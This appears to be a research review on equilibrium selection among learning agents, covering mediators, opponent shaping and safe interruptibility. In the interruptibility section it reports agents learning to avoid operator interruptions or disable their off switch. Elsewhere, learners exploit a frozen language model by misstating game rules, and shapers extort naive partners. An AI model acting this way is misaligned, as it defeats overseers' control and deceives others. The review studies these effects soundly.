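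In 20 runs of the stag hunt, the players began to follow the advice after only a few updates, but the advice itself took longer to improve. It was nearly random at first, so the players moved toward hunting stag half the time. As the advice improved, they followed its recommendations to hunt stag, and from then on the mediator paid only the shrinking bonus.

### When the mediator doesn't know how the players learn

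Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, doubt that low regret is a realistic assumption for people or for agents with limited memory. Keeping regret low usually requires taking the whole history into account, and people give too much weight to recent experience. They study Markovian learners, whose next policy depends only on the current policy and rewards. The mediator doesn't know the learners' exact update rule, but it has a list of candidates that includes the right one and can simulate each. It gets a single attempt with the real learners, over a fixed number of steps.

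If the mediator knows that the learners follow the replicator rule, it can bring them as close as it likes to the target in a finite number of steps. This works from any starting point that gives every action some probability, as long as the limit on payments is high enough. The proof uses payments that make each action's advantage proportional to log(π*/π), where π is the action's current probability and π* is its target probability. The push is therefore strongest for the actions furthest below target, and it fades as the learners approach it.

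With an unknown rule, the mediator has to choose payments that work for several kinds of learner. Huang and colleagues tested this on a stag hunt with a tipping point of 2/3, where the learners' average learning rate was either 0.7 or 1.0. They trained one payment strategy for each rate, and a third that updates its belief about the rate as it watches the learners. Success means ending within 0.01 of the best total payoff:

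| Payment strategy | Success, slow learners | Cost, slow learners | Success, fast learners | Cost, fast learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Built for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Updates its belief | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Treating fast learners as slow wastes about a third of the money, while treating slow learners as fast usually wastes all of it. The strategy that updates its estimate of learning speed avoids most of both losses, though it still fails with slow learners about one time in eight.

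Some learners are harder to identify. In another experiment, ten agents each belonged to one of three types, giving 59,049 possible combinations. Two of the types were greedy and learned more slowly once their payments passed a threshold, which could prolong the payments. Below the threshold they behaved like the other agents, so small payments couldn't reveal them. Huang and colleagues trained the mediator to choose early payments that would expose the differences. It identified the agents' types almost perfectly after 30 steps, while a mediator that varied its payments at random needed more than 300.

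The mediator may not need to see the agents' policies. In a stag hunt on a grid, both agents used neural networks with thousands of parameters, and a payment strategy based only on their recent moves still got them to hunt stag. Huang and colleagues score the policy reached at the final step, so their results don't directly show whether it would last without payments. It probably would in the stag hunt, since the target is an equilibrium with its own basin of attraction.

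### Advertising that reaches only some players

A mediator with no money can still try persuasion. In *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising*, Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2009) studied campaigns that only some people follow, and only temporarily. The authority recommends an action to every player, and each accepts with probability α (here a share of the population, not a bonus). While those players follow the advice, the others settle into an equilibrium among themselves. After the campaign ends, everyone switches to better replies until nobody wants to change.

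How large α must be depends on the game. *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy*, a talk by the same researchers, illustrates cost sharing with two roads between the same two points. One road costs 1 in total, the other costs n, and the drivers on each road split its cost. If n is 100 and 100 drivers all use the expensive road, each pays 1. A driver who moves to the cheap road alone also pays 1, so nobody has a reason to move. But once one driver follows the advice and moves, the next would pay only 1/2 on the cheap road, and soon everyone switches.

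For cost-sharing games in general, Balcan and colleagues prove that a campaign works for any α above zero. The expected cost of the final equilibrium exceeds the optimum by at most a factor proportional to (log n)/α, whereas the worst equilibrium can cost n times the optimum.

Party affiliation games, in which players want to match some neighbours and differ from others, have a sharp threshold when half the players follow the campaign, at least if everyone has enough neighbours. In the simplest case, everyone wants to match the majority of their neighbours. If 40% follow the campaign, the others still see a majority for the old convention and keep to it, and the 40% return to it when the campaign ends. If 60% follow, the others see a majority for the new convention and switch.

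In some games, advice can fail even when almost every agent follows it. Balcan and colleagues give an example in which n jobs each choose among n machines that run them at different speeds. Even if n − 2 of the jobs follow the advice, the final equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. By contrast, *Near Optimality in Covering and Packing Games* (2011) extends the campaign model to games in which agents have to meet shared requirements or divide limited capacity, and finds that reaching a small constant fraction of the agents is enough.

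Zhang and colleagues object that such a campaign relies on players obeying for a time against their own interests. Their payments make obedience worthwhile for everyone, but the mediator needs a budget and has to watch what each player does. For the drivers on the expensive road, persuading one person would be far simpler. In a large population of hare hunters, a campaign would have to persuade more than 60% to pass the tipping point, so a promise to cover failed hunts looks like the better plan.

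## Learners that shape other learners

A hunter who wants a partner to switch from hare to stag can keep hunting stag alone, even without a mediator to pay for failed hunts. Each failed hunt earns the hunter 0 instead of the 1.5 from a hare, but it gives a partner who learns from experience a reason to try stag. Once the partner switches, both earn 3 a round, 1.5 more than from hunting hare. If later rounds count as much as early ones, the hunter gains overall as long as the partner switches before the game is half over.

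An independent learner won't discover this plan, because it treats its partner as part of the environment, and in that environment hunting stag alone loses. Opponent shaping is learning that accounts for how one's own behaviour changes what other learners learn. Despite the name, it works on partners as well as rivals.

### Looking one step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known early method, LOLA. Suppose each of two learners has a single policy parameter, θ1 or θ2, and their expected returns are V1 and V2. An ordinary policy-gradient learner, which this literature calls naive, moves θ1 in the direction ∂V1/∂θ1. A LOLA learner assumes that the other is about to take a naive step,

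Δθ2 = η × ∂V2/∂θ2,

where η is the assumed step size. It then tries to raise its own return after that step, V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2). For a small step this is approximately

V1(θ1, θ2) + Δθ2 × ∂V1/∂θ2.

LOLA differentiates this expression with respect to θ1, treating the last factor as fixed so that the learner concentrates on influencing the other's step. The direction of its update is

∂V1/∂θ1 + η × ∂V1/∂θ2 × ∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2.

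In the extra term, ∂V1/∂θ2 measures how much learner 1 gains when θ2 rises. The second derivative measures how much a rise in θ1 strengthens learner 2's incentive to raise θ2. Their product rewards learner 1 for behaviour that teaches learner 2 to act in learner 1's interest.

In the running stag hunt, the parameters can be the probabilities x and y that the first and second hunters hunt stag. The first hunter's naive gradient is 2.5y − 1.5, and LOLA adds η × (2.5x + 0.5) × 2.5. This extra term is always positive, because a hunter gains when the partner hunts stag more often, and hunting stag more often makes stag more attractive to the partner. With η at 0.1, the term acts like a bonus of between 0.125 and 0.75 for hunting stag, with no outside subsidy. If both hunters start at the same probability, the tipping point falls from 0.6 to about 0.51 when one of them uses LOLA, and to 0.44 when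 both do.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players remember the last round. Permanent defection is an equilibrium of this game, and so is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Mutual cooperation pays −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and ended up playing tit-for-tat 81% of the time.

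LOLA needs the other player's parameters (or an estimate of them), payoffs and learning rule, and it looks only one update ahead. Later methods relax these limits. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS, 2022) treats the other player's successive updates as moves in a longer game and learns by trial and error where to steer that player. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) shows that the same two-part gradient applies whenever the other player has an internal state that changes smoothly with experience. In LOLA that state is the player's parameters, but it can also be a belief, which is much smaller and easier to predict.

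### The part of the update that selects

*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended the look-ahead to several updates by every player. Its algorithm, Meta-MAPG, simulates these updates against randomly drawn partners and adjusts the learner's starting parameters so that the learner does well throughout them. The aim was fast adaptation to new partners, but Shcherbinin and colleagues use the algorithm to influence which equilibrium learners reach.

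They split its update into the ordinary gradient, an own-learning correction and a peer-learning correction. The own-learning correction accounts for how a learner's present policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning correction for how it affects everyone else's. With a single look-ahead step of size α, the two corrections for learner 1 are approximately

own-learning: α × ∂V1/∂θ1 × ∂²V1/∂θ1²

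peer-learning: α × ∂V1/∂θ2 × ∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2.

The peer-learning correction is LOLA's extra term. At a Nash equilibrium, learner 1 can't gain by adjusting its own policy, so ∂V1/∂θ1 is zero and the own-learning correction vanishes. Learner 1 might still gain from a change in the other's policy, so the peer-learning correction generally remains. The tipping point of 0.6 is itself an equilibrium, so only the peer-learning correction moves it and thereby changes the basins.

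The experiments fit this account closely. Shcherbinin and colleagues switched the corrections on and off in 100 matched runs of each game, and counted how often the learners ended up cooperating:

| Update | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient only | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning | 42% | 32% |
| With both | 42% | 37% |

The gap between 32% and 37% is well within the noise. On a 21-by-21 grid of starting points for the stag hunt, the full update enlarged the cooperative basin from 27.0% to 42.6%. It added 72 starting points, mostly close to the old boundary, and lost none. Strengthening the correction raised the share as high as 62.8%. With ordinary gradient steps of matching size, the share was 27.2%, so the improvement came from the direction of the steps, not their length.

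Shcherbinin and colleagues also prove that a weak enough correction enlarges the region from which learners are certain to converge to the target or a point near it, if the correction points toward the target when learners are close to it. They didn't measure this condition directly. On the grid, the first correction pointed closely toward stag-stag, with an average cosine of 0.83 (1 would be exactly toward it), but in another game it could point elsewhere.

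### Shape, then cool

A permanent correction shifts the point where learners settle, because they settle where the ordinary gradient and the correction cancel out. At an equilibrium of the original game, the ordinary gradient is zero, so a nonzero correction pushes learners away from it.

The earlier Cournot example, with a price of 12 minus the two firms' total output, shows the effect. Each firm gains when the other produces less, and producing more gives the other a reason to produce less, so LOLA's extra term pushes output up. With η at 0.5, the firms come to rest here:

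| Who uses LOLA | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Firm 1 only | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both firms | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.5 and 11.5 |

When both firms use the LOLA correction, each raises its output because it expects the other to produce less, and neither does. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant", because a LOLA learner assumes that it can shape a naive opponent and need not adapt to being shaped itself. Only the first row is an equilibrium of the original game. If the firms drop the correction, both return to producing 4.

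Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose a schedule they call shape-then-cool. The learners multiply the correction by a strength λ, which stays high during a warm-up. After that, λ drops to zero or shrinks fast enough that the corrections can cause only a limited total movement. For example, if the nth update has a step size of 1/n, λ can also shrink like 1/n. The corrections then scale with 1/n², so their sum is finite, while the ordinary steps add up without limit and can undo any displacement. The learners provably converge to the original equilibrium if they are inside its attraction region when the cooling starts and remain there.

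Across 80 matched stag hunt runs, learners cooperated in 31.25% with the ordinary gradient, 41.25% with a permanent correction and 42.5% with shape-then-cool. Cooling preserved the gain, but leaving the correction on did no detectable harm, probably because these learners use logistic policies. Such policies change more slowly as they approach 0 or 1, so the correction fades by itself as the learners near stag-stag. It does not fade by itself for the Cournot firms.

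The results with neural networks are much weaker, so the case for peer-learning as a selector of equilibria rests on small games so far. In an Overcooked kitchen where neither cook can make soup alone, the median return was zero for every method. Learners with only the peer-learning correction had the highest average return, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for ordinary learners, but nearly all of the 4.77 came from one run out of 25 that scored 117. None of the 25 shape-then-cool runs learned the task, perhaps because the fixed warm-up ended before they had reached a useful basin. In a neural version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every method ended in defection.

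### Who gains

When one learner shapes another, both can benefit. In the LOLA experiments, two naive learners earned −1.99 each in the prisoner's dilemma. When one of them switched to LOLA, it earned −1.28 and its naive partner earned −1.54. Two LOLA learners did even better, earning −1.04 each. Foerster and colleagues also tested a learner that anticipates LOLA updates instead of naive ones. It earned −1.17 against a LOLA learner, so the extra level of anticipation brought no gain.

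More capable shapers are less generous. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that LOLA with many look-ahead steps extorts naive learners, meaning it gets them to cooperate while cooperating less itself. The update rule in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar effect, although it uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. Lee and colleagues obtained the rule by training a network to produce policy updates that maximise an agent's return over a whole lifetime of learning, against naive learners, copies of itself and other opponents.

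After 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the shaper in only 16.4%. The shaper's reward per round had doubled and the naive learner's had halved. Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with the shaper's final policy fixed throughout, and the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. Its cooperation had depended on how the shaper's policy kept changing, so the shaper could not establish cooperation as a convention and then stop changing its policy.

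When two agents using the same rule met, they cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. Shapers of different kinds can do much worse when they meet. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each would like to go straight while the other swerves. M-FOS and another shaping method, SHAPER, had learned to go straight because naive learners give way. Lee and colleagues' agent didn't give way, so they mostly crashed. In their stag hunt tournament, the same agent out-earned every opponent but finished fifth. The only way to out-earn a partner in that game is to hunt hare while the partner hunts stag, which gives up the larger reward for hunting stag together.

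Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* how mutual extortion can turn into cooperation. Their agents are sequence models, which can use the history of play to adapt to a partner within a game without changing their weights. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple players with fixed, randomly chosen reactions to the last round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had.

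Weis and colleagues examined the process in stages. An agent that trained only with the simple players learned to work out a partner's strategy and switch to the best reply. Because it adapted in this way, a new agent training against it learned to extort it. When two extorting agents then trained together, each pushed the other toward more cooperation, first within games and then through changes to their weights.

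With the mixed set of partners, the agents reached this cooperative outcome without separate stages. When they trained only with other learners, they ended up defecting. They also defected when given labels identifying their partners, because they no longer had to learn to adapt. A designer could therefore steer two selfish learners toward cooperation just by choosing whom else they practise with.

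### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested shaping between two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. The naive copy updates its weights after every 20-round game. The shaper updates only after a series of five games, to maximise its total reward over the series, and its prompt includes a running count of past outcomes. It therefore experiences the other model's learning as a consequence of its own play. Average rewards per round after training were:

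| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |

In the stag hunt, 90% of the naive pairs settled on hare, while all the pairs with a shaper settled on stag. In chicken, naive pairs reached either of the two equilibria, but the shaper consistently got the one it preferred. Both results are clear cases of equilibrium selection. The prisoner's dilemma result is exploitation, because the partner could have earned a payoff of at least 1 per round by always defecting. Giving a naive learner a summary of past play wasn't enough to produce these effects. The models chose single-word actions and couldn't negotiate, so the experiment provides little evidence about shaping through conversation.

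Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, aimed for cooperation that others can't exploit. Ordinary reinforcement learning led all the model families they tried toward greedy play. They added a shaping method called Advantage Alignment, which avoids LOLA's second derivatives. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. If A1 and A2 are the two players' advantages, player 1 replaces its own advantage at time t with

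A1(t) + βγ × A2(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A1(k),

where the sum runs over earlier rounds k, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of shaping. When player 1 has recently done well, the sum is positive and the extra term reinforces actions that help player 2. When player 1 has done badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt player 2. The agent therefore learns to reciprocate. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups, which adds up such a term for every other player.

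In the prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues' agents averaged 2.96 points a round with the shaping term and 1.0 without it. The researchers then froze the trained agents and trained new, purely selfish learners against them. The new learners came to cooperate because that was the best reply. The same kind of learner had found ways to exploit a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, for example by misstating the rules of a bargaining game. The frozen agents no longer learn, but they still respond to their partner's actions, unlike an agent that always plays one action. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, so the method isn't fully reliable. It also needs access to the other player's rewards during training, though not afterwards.

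### Guiding one member of a team

A designer can also deliberately use one agent's influence on the others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a single agent an additional goal and leave its teammates to adapt. The agent trains on the team's reward plus a reward for meeting this goal. A small network, which they call a pre-policy, combines the agent's observations with a measure of the goal and feeds the result into the agent's learning algorithm.

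In the card game Hanabi, the additional goal was to follow a particular human convention. Teams with one guided agent followed it consistently, while unguided teams mostly didn't, and the guided teams also scored higher. Without the pre-policy, the additional reward still established the convention, but teams played the game less well. In a navigation task, independent Q-learners with one guided agent did about as well as a method that trains the whole team centrally.

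Guiding one agent also worked better than two methods that guide every agent. Liu and colleagues think this is because it is hard to give several agents goals that don't conflict. Those methods also use a different type of guidance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the advantage of guiding only one agent. The designer needs to know how the agents influence one another, and Liu and colleagues chose the guided agent in advance, without a general method for finding the best candidate. The teammates shared a reward, so they had no reason to resist.

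### Leading or following

A LOLA agent tries to change what its partner learns. ConventionPlay, from Sriraman and colleagues, instead assumes that the partner's policy is fixed but may include several conventions. Its agent has to find out whether the partner will follow its lead, and tries to get the partner to use the best of them.

Sriraman and colleagues first train a set of agents that each know one convention. They then train followers that can each adapt to only some of those conventions. The final agent trains with both groups. It can't always insist on the most valuable convention, because some followers can't adapt to it. But if it always copied its partner, it wouldn't make use of the other followers' ability to adapt.

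In one task, two agents must meet at one of four landmarks with different values. The trained agent heads for the most valuable landmark first. If its partner doesn't follow, it tries the next best, and if the partner never adapts, it goes to the landmark the partner chose. With adaptive partners, it earned 88.8% of the best return possible with each partner, compared with 81.1% for the best alternative method. In a matching game with unequal payoffs, the figures were 75.2% and 65.4%. When all conventions were equally valuable, trying to lead the partner brought little or no advantage.

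The agent is less successful with a copy of itself. In the matching game with unequal payoffs, two copies achieved 60.4%, while two agents from another method achieved 91.7%. Two copies may have trouble agreeing because the agent trained with partners that stick to one convention and partners that follow, but with no other agent that tries to lead.

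## Interruptions and discarded experience

Opponent shaping works because a learner adapts to whatever its partner does, and the learner adapts in the same way when a person chooses the partner's actions. An operator who takes over a robot to prevent an accident only wants to change what the robot does at that moment, but the robot and the agents around it keep learning during the override.

### One learner and a stop button

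*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time that the robot goes outside, it rains, and an operator has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the shutdowns, which were meant only to keep the robot dry, give it a reason to stay indoors and sort.

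"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an interruption by a rule for when it starts, a policy the agent must follow while it lasts, and a probability θ that the agent obeys when the operator presses the button. A learner is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again, whatever the rule and the imposed policy. θ has to rise toward 1, but slowly, because an agent that always obeys might never try some actions. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, θ = 1 − 1/ln t, the agent would still ignore the button about 7% of the time after a million steps.

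Whether a learner is safely interruptible depends on how it updates its value estimates. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the next state, even if the agent doesn't take that action. Sarsa, a similar rule, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes. Suppose the best next action is worth 1, the action an operator imposes is worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Q-learning counts the next step as 0.9. If the operator intervenes half the time, Sarsa counts it as 0.45 on average, so a Sarsa agent learns to avoid places where interruptions are common. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't, unless its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed one.

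Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found the same split in a small grid world where an agent could disable its off switch. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary method that searches for the highest-earning policy disabled it. Another grid showed a drawback of ignoring overrides. Drinking whisky there made an agent's later moves partly random, and the two learners that had left the switch alone drank it.

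An override has these effects only on agents that are still learning. In *Enter the Matrix*, a 2017 paper on interruptible agents, an agent whose operator did not use the override button until after training never learned to disable it. It received a total reward of 5,655 instead of 9,967.

### Two cars on a narrow road

When several agents learn together, interrupting one can change the behaviour of another that was not interrupted. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Each car's reward is higher if it arrives quickly and lower if it gets too close to the vehicle in front. Without interruptions, the cars learn to drive fast with a large gap between them.

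Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he is afraid of a collision. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow closely, which incurs a small penalty but avoids a larger delay. If Adam later needs to brake because of snow, he can't do it safely. A malicious Adam could deliberately teach Bob's car a dangerous habit in the same way.

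Using a safely interruptible single-agent algorithm in each car wouldn't solve this. The single-agent definition compares what an agent learns with the best policy, but here the best policy for one car depends on what the other does, and the two may never settle down. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility, which concerns each step of learning instead of its end point. It has two conditions:

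- **Exploration.** There is a schedule on which θ approaches 1 while the agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
- **Independence.** Given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action taken, the probabilities of the possible next estimates don't depend on θ.

### Joint actions and the matching game

Joint action learners see what every agent does and keep a separate estimate for each combination of actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that these learners meet both conditions if exploration declines slowly enough and the update rule doesn't itself use θ. Once the state and everyone's actions are fixed, the reward and the next state don't depend on who chose those actions. Interruptions therefore change how often a combination comes up, but not what the agents learn from it. The drawback is the size of the table. With ten agents and two actions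 each, a joint action learner needs 1,024 estimates per state, while an independent learner needs two.

Independent learners fail the independence condition even in a very simple game. Two players each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match and nothing otherwise. When the operator interrupts, the first player must play 0 and the second must play 1. Suppose the second player currently prefers 1 and, with probability ε, explores by picking either action at random. If the first player plays 0, it earns a reward only when the operator leaves the second player alone (probability 1 − θ) and that player happens to explore and pick 0 (probability ε/2). The chance of a reward is therefore

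(ε/2)(1 − θ).

With ε at 0.1, this is 5% without interruptions and 0.5% when θ is 0.9. The first player records only its own action and reward, so it can't distinguish an interrupted partner from one that prefers action 1.

In the running stag hunt, the same dependence creates a tipping point. Suppose both hunters hunt stag, but an operator sends the first after hares in a share θ of rounds. The second hunter now earns 3(1 − θ) on average from stag and 2 − 0.5θ from hare, so hare becomes the better choice once θ passes 0.4. If the second hunter switches, the first hunter's own stag hunts start to fail, which gives it a reason to switch too, and both are hunting hares when the operator stops interfering.

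### Ten rounds that settle a convention

The matching-game proof shows that interruptions affect learning, but not that they change which convention the learners settle on. A made-up example shows how they could. Two Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.1 play the matching game. All their estimates start at 0. They choose at random when their estimates are tied and otherwise choose the action with the higher estimate. An operator forces the first player to choose action 0 for the opening rounds.

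Whenever the partner plays 1, it earns nothing, and its estimate for 1 stays at 0. The first time it plays 0, it earns 1, and its estimate for 0 rises to 0.1. From then on it prefers 0. After ten rewarded plays, its estimate for 0 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The first player has been learning from its imposed actions and has the same estimates.

Once the operator stops intervening, both players choose action 0, earn a reward of 1 and raise their estimates for action 0. Without the override, the two conventions would have been equally likely. A little exploration would rarely undo the result. Even if both players tried action 1 in the same round, their estimates for it would rise only to 0.1.

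Switching off learning in the held player wouldn't have prevented this. That player would come out of the override with no preference, but its partner would be playing 0, so it would soon learn that only 0 is rewarded.

### Deleting the interrupted rounds

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose telling every agent, at the end of each round, whether the operator interrupted anyone. All the agents then delete the interrupted rounds before learning. In the remaining rounds of the matching game, the second player picks 0 with probability ε/2, just as it would without interruptions. The researchers prove that independent learners then meet both conditions. In the ten-round example, both players' estimates would be 0 when the override ended, and either convention could still emerge.

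Deleting every round in which any agent is interrupted can waste a lot of experience. If an operator independently interrupts each of two agents in 90% of rounds, only 1% of rounds are left to learn from.

Deletion can also introduce bias when the decision to delete depends on how an action turned out. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short note that both of the founding papers cite, gives an example. With a discount factor of 0.9, action *b* is worth 0.45 and action *a* is worth 0.30. Action *a* sometimes leads to a state in which the operator always interrupts, and the agent then deletes the whole episode. Only the better outcomes of *a* remain, so the agent's estimate for *a* rises to 0.60. The agent switches to *a*, which is worse and also makes interruptions more likely.

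El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this problem because their operator decides whether to interrupt before seeing the result of the action. Given the state and all the actions, an interruption carries no information about the reward. An operator who waited to see the result before labeling the action an interruption would break that assumption.

A designer can also use biased deletion to choose an equilibrium. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this in a grid world built around the Climb Game, in which both players receive the same reward:

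| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Play B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Play C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best equilibrium is for both agents to play A, but against a partner who chooses at random, A averages about −6.3 and C about 1.7. Ordinary independent learners therefore tend to move away from A. Palmer and colleagues trained neural-network agents that estimated the range of rewards each action brings when the players coordinate, and discarded most episodes whose rewards fell below that range. Discarding the −30 rewards makes A look much better. These agents mostly reached the best equilibrium, even when neither could see the other's choice. Agents that kept learning from nearly all their bad episodes tended to settle on outcomes with lower rewards.

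The method works because it makes agents too optimistic, which is risky with an unreliable partner. A stag hunter who forgets every failed hunt will value hunting stag at 3, no matter how rarely the partner joins in.

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they discard responses that hit a length limit. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) trained models to write code and found that discarding more of these responses made outputs grow toward the limit faster and become less varied. As in the example with actions a and b, the learner drifted toward the outcome that the trainers were discarding. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which so many responses reached the limit that discarding them removed most of the data, and learning stalled until the developers raised the limit.

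An alternative is to keep the unfinished responses and count them as failures, but some would have succeeded if allowed to finish. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2.7% rate of such errors for one method. These cases involve one learner at a time, so they are evidence that deletion biases learning, but not that it steers learners toward particular conventions.

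### Same updates, different frequencies

Even when both conditions are met, interruptions may favour one of several equilibria. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that interruptions can cause agents to update some actions in some states more often than others. Their definition requires that interruptions not change what an agent learns from a given experience, but it doesn't restrict how they affect the frequency of that experience.

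Suppose two joint action learners play the ten-round example, and each plays its part in whichever combination has the highest estimate. After ten matches on 0, their estimate for both playing 0 is 0.65, while their estimate for both playing 1 is still 0. They continue with 0 after the operator stops intervening, although every update satisfied the independence condition. Exploration will eventually teach them that matching on 1 earns the same reward, but that gives them no reason to switch.

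Deleting the interrupted rounds would remove the bias in this example because the game has only one state. In a game with more states, deletion removes the imposed moves but not their consequences. If an operator keeps walking two hunters back to a field full of hares, the rounds after each override begin in that field. Those rounds are not deleted, so the hunters learn from them and get more practice at hunting hares.

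### Tests with neural networks

The case that interruptions can steer a group is mainly theoretical. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved their results for agents that store each estimate separately in a table, and left neural networks to future work. They expected a network to overfit the states that operators push agents into, and suggested training it more often on experience from agents that had gone a long time without interruption. The later experiments test parts of the mechanism, but in none of them did researchers take control of one of several neural-network learners, release it, and then check which convention the group kept.

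An override can keep influencing deep Q-learners after it ends, because they usually train repeatedly on a memory of past rounds, which could include rounds from when an operator was in control. In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) studied a more general version of this problem, in which old rounds become misleading because the other agents have since changed their behaviour. One of their solutions, giving obsolete rounds less weight instead of deleting them, worked in a StarCraft combat task, though they didn't test interruptions.

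While acting, an agent can still remember experience that was left out of its weight updates. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to fly through traffic while a supervisor sometimes steered it for up to two seconds. They left the interrupted steps out of the main policy update but kept them for the network's memory and value estimates.

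They then compared flights with and without an override from the same starting conditions. With a standard network, in about 15% of pairs the interrupted flight crashed after the drone regained control and the uninterrupted flight did not. This happened in 4% to 6% of pairs with networks that received a signal about the override. Clearing the memory when the drone regained control made things worse, because it also erased useful information about the traffic.

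The closest evidence for the multi-agent case is the Hanabi experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which guiding one member steered the whole team. That member still chose its own moves, so it was learning the convention too. By contrast, when an operator overrides an agent, its partners can learn a convention that the agent never chose.

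## How training choices decide a shared code

A code is also a convention, because any signal can stand for anything as long as sender and receiver agree. Agents that learn to communicate can therefore settle on different codes, just as drivers can settle on different sides of the road. An operator who overrides an agent's actions may accidentally decide which convention agents adopt. People who train communicating agents also influence the code through ordinary decisions, such as whether to penalize long messages or how often to give a speaker a new partner.

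### Two perfect codes

The standard model is the Lewis signalling game, from David Lewis's 1969 book on convention. Suppose a lookout can see whether the stag is to the north or the south, which are equally likely, and a hunter can't. The lookout raises a red or a blue flag, and the hunter goes north or south. Both earn 1 if the hunter goes the right way and nothing otherwise. Each has four strategies, and the average payoffs are the same for both:

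| | Red: go north, blue: go south | Red: go south, blue: go north | Always go north | Always go south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red for north, blue for south | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blue for north, red for south | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always red | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always blue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two of the sixteen combinations are perfect codes, and in both of them a player who changes strategy alone earns less. Another four are babbling equilibria, in which the lookout always raises the same flag and the hunter always goes the same way. Neither player can do better by changing alone, because the hunter learns nothing from the flag and would go the same way whichever flag was raised.

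With n states and n signals there are n! perfect codes, which makes 6 for three states and 40,320 for eight. They all have the same payoff, so neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance distinguishes between them. Which code the learners settle on must therefore depend on something other than the payoffs.

### When learning gets stuck

In *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (2007), Huttegger studied the game with the replicator equation. When two states are equally likely, almost every starting point leads to a perfect code. When one state is more likely than the other, sizeable regions of starting points don't lead to one.

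The reason is easiest to see from the hunter's side. Suppose the lookouts in a population raise the blue flag with probability a when the stag is north and b when it is south. A hunter who always goes north would gain by going south on blue if

P(south) × b > P(north) × a.

If north and south are equally likely, this holds whenever b is even slightly above a. (If b is below a, the red flag is the one that points south.) So almost any accidental pattern in the flags gives hunters a reason to watch them, and lookouts then have a reason to make them clearer. But if the stag is north 90% of the time, b has to be more than nine times a. If a is 20%, no value of b is high enough. The hunters keep going north and are right 90% of the time, so the lookouts have no reason to make the flags clearer.

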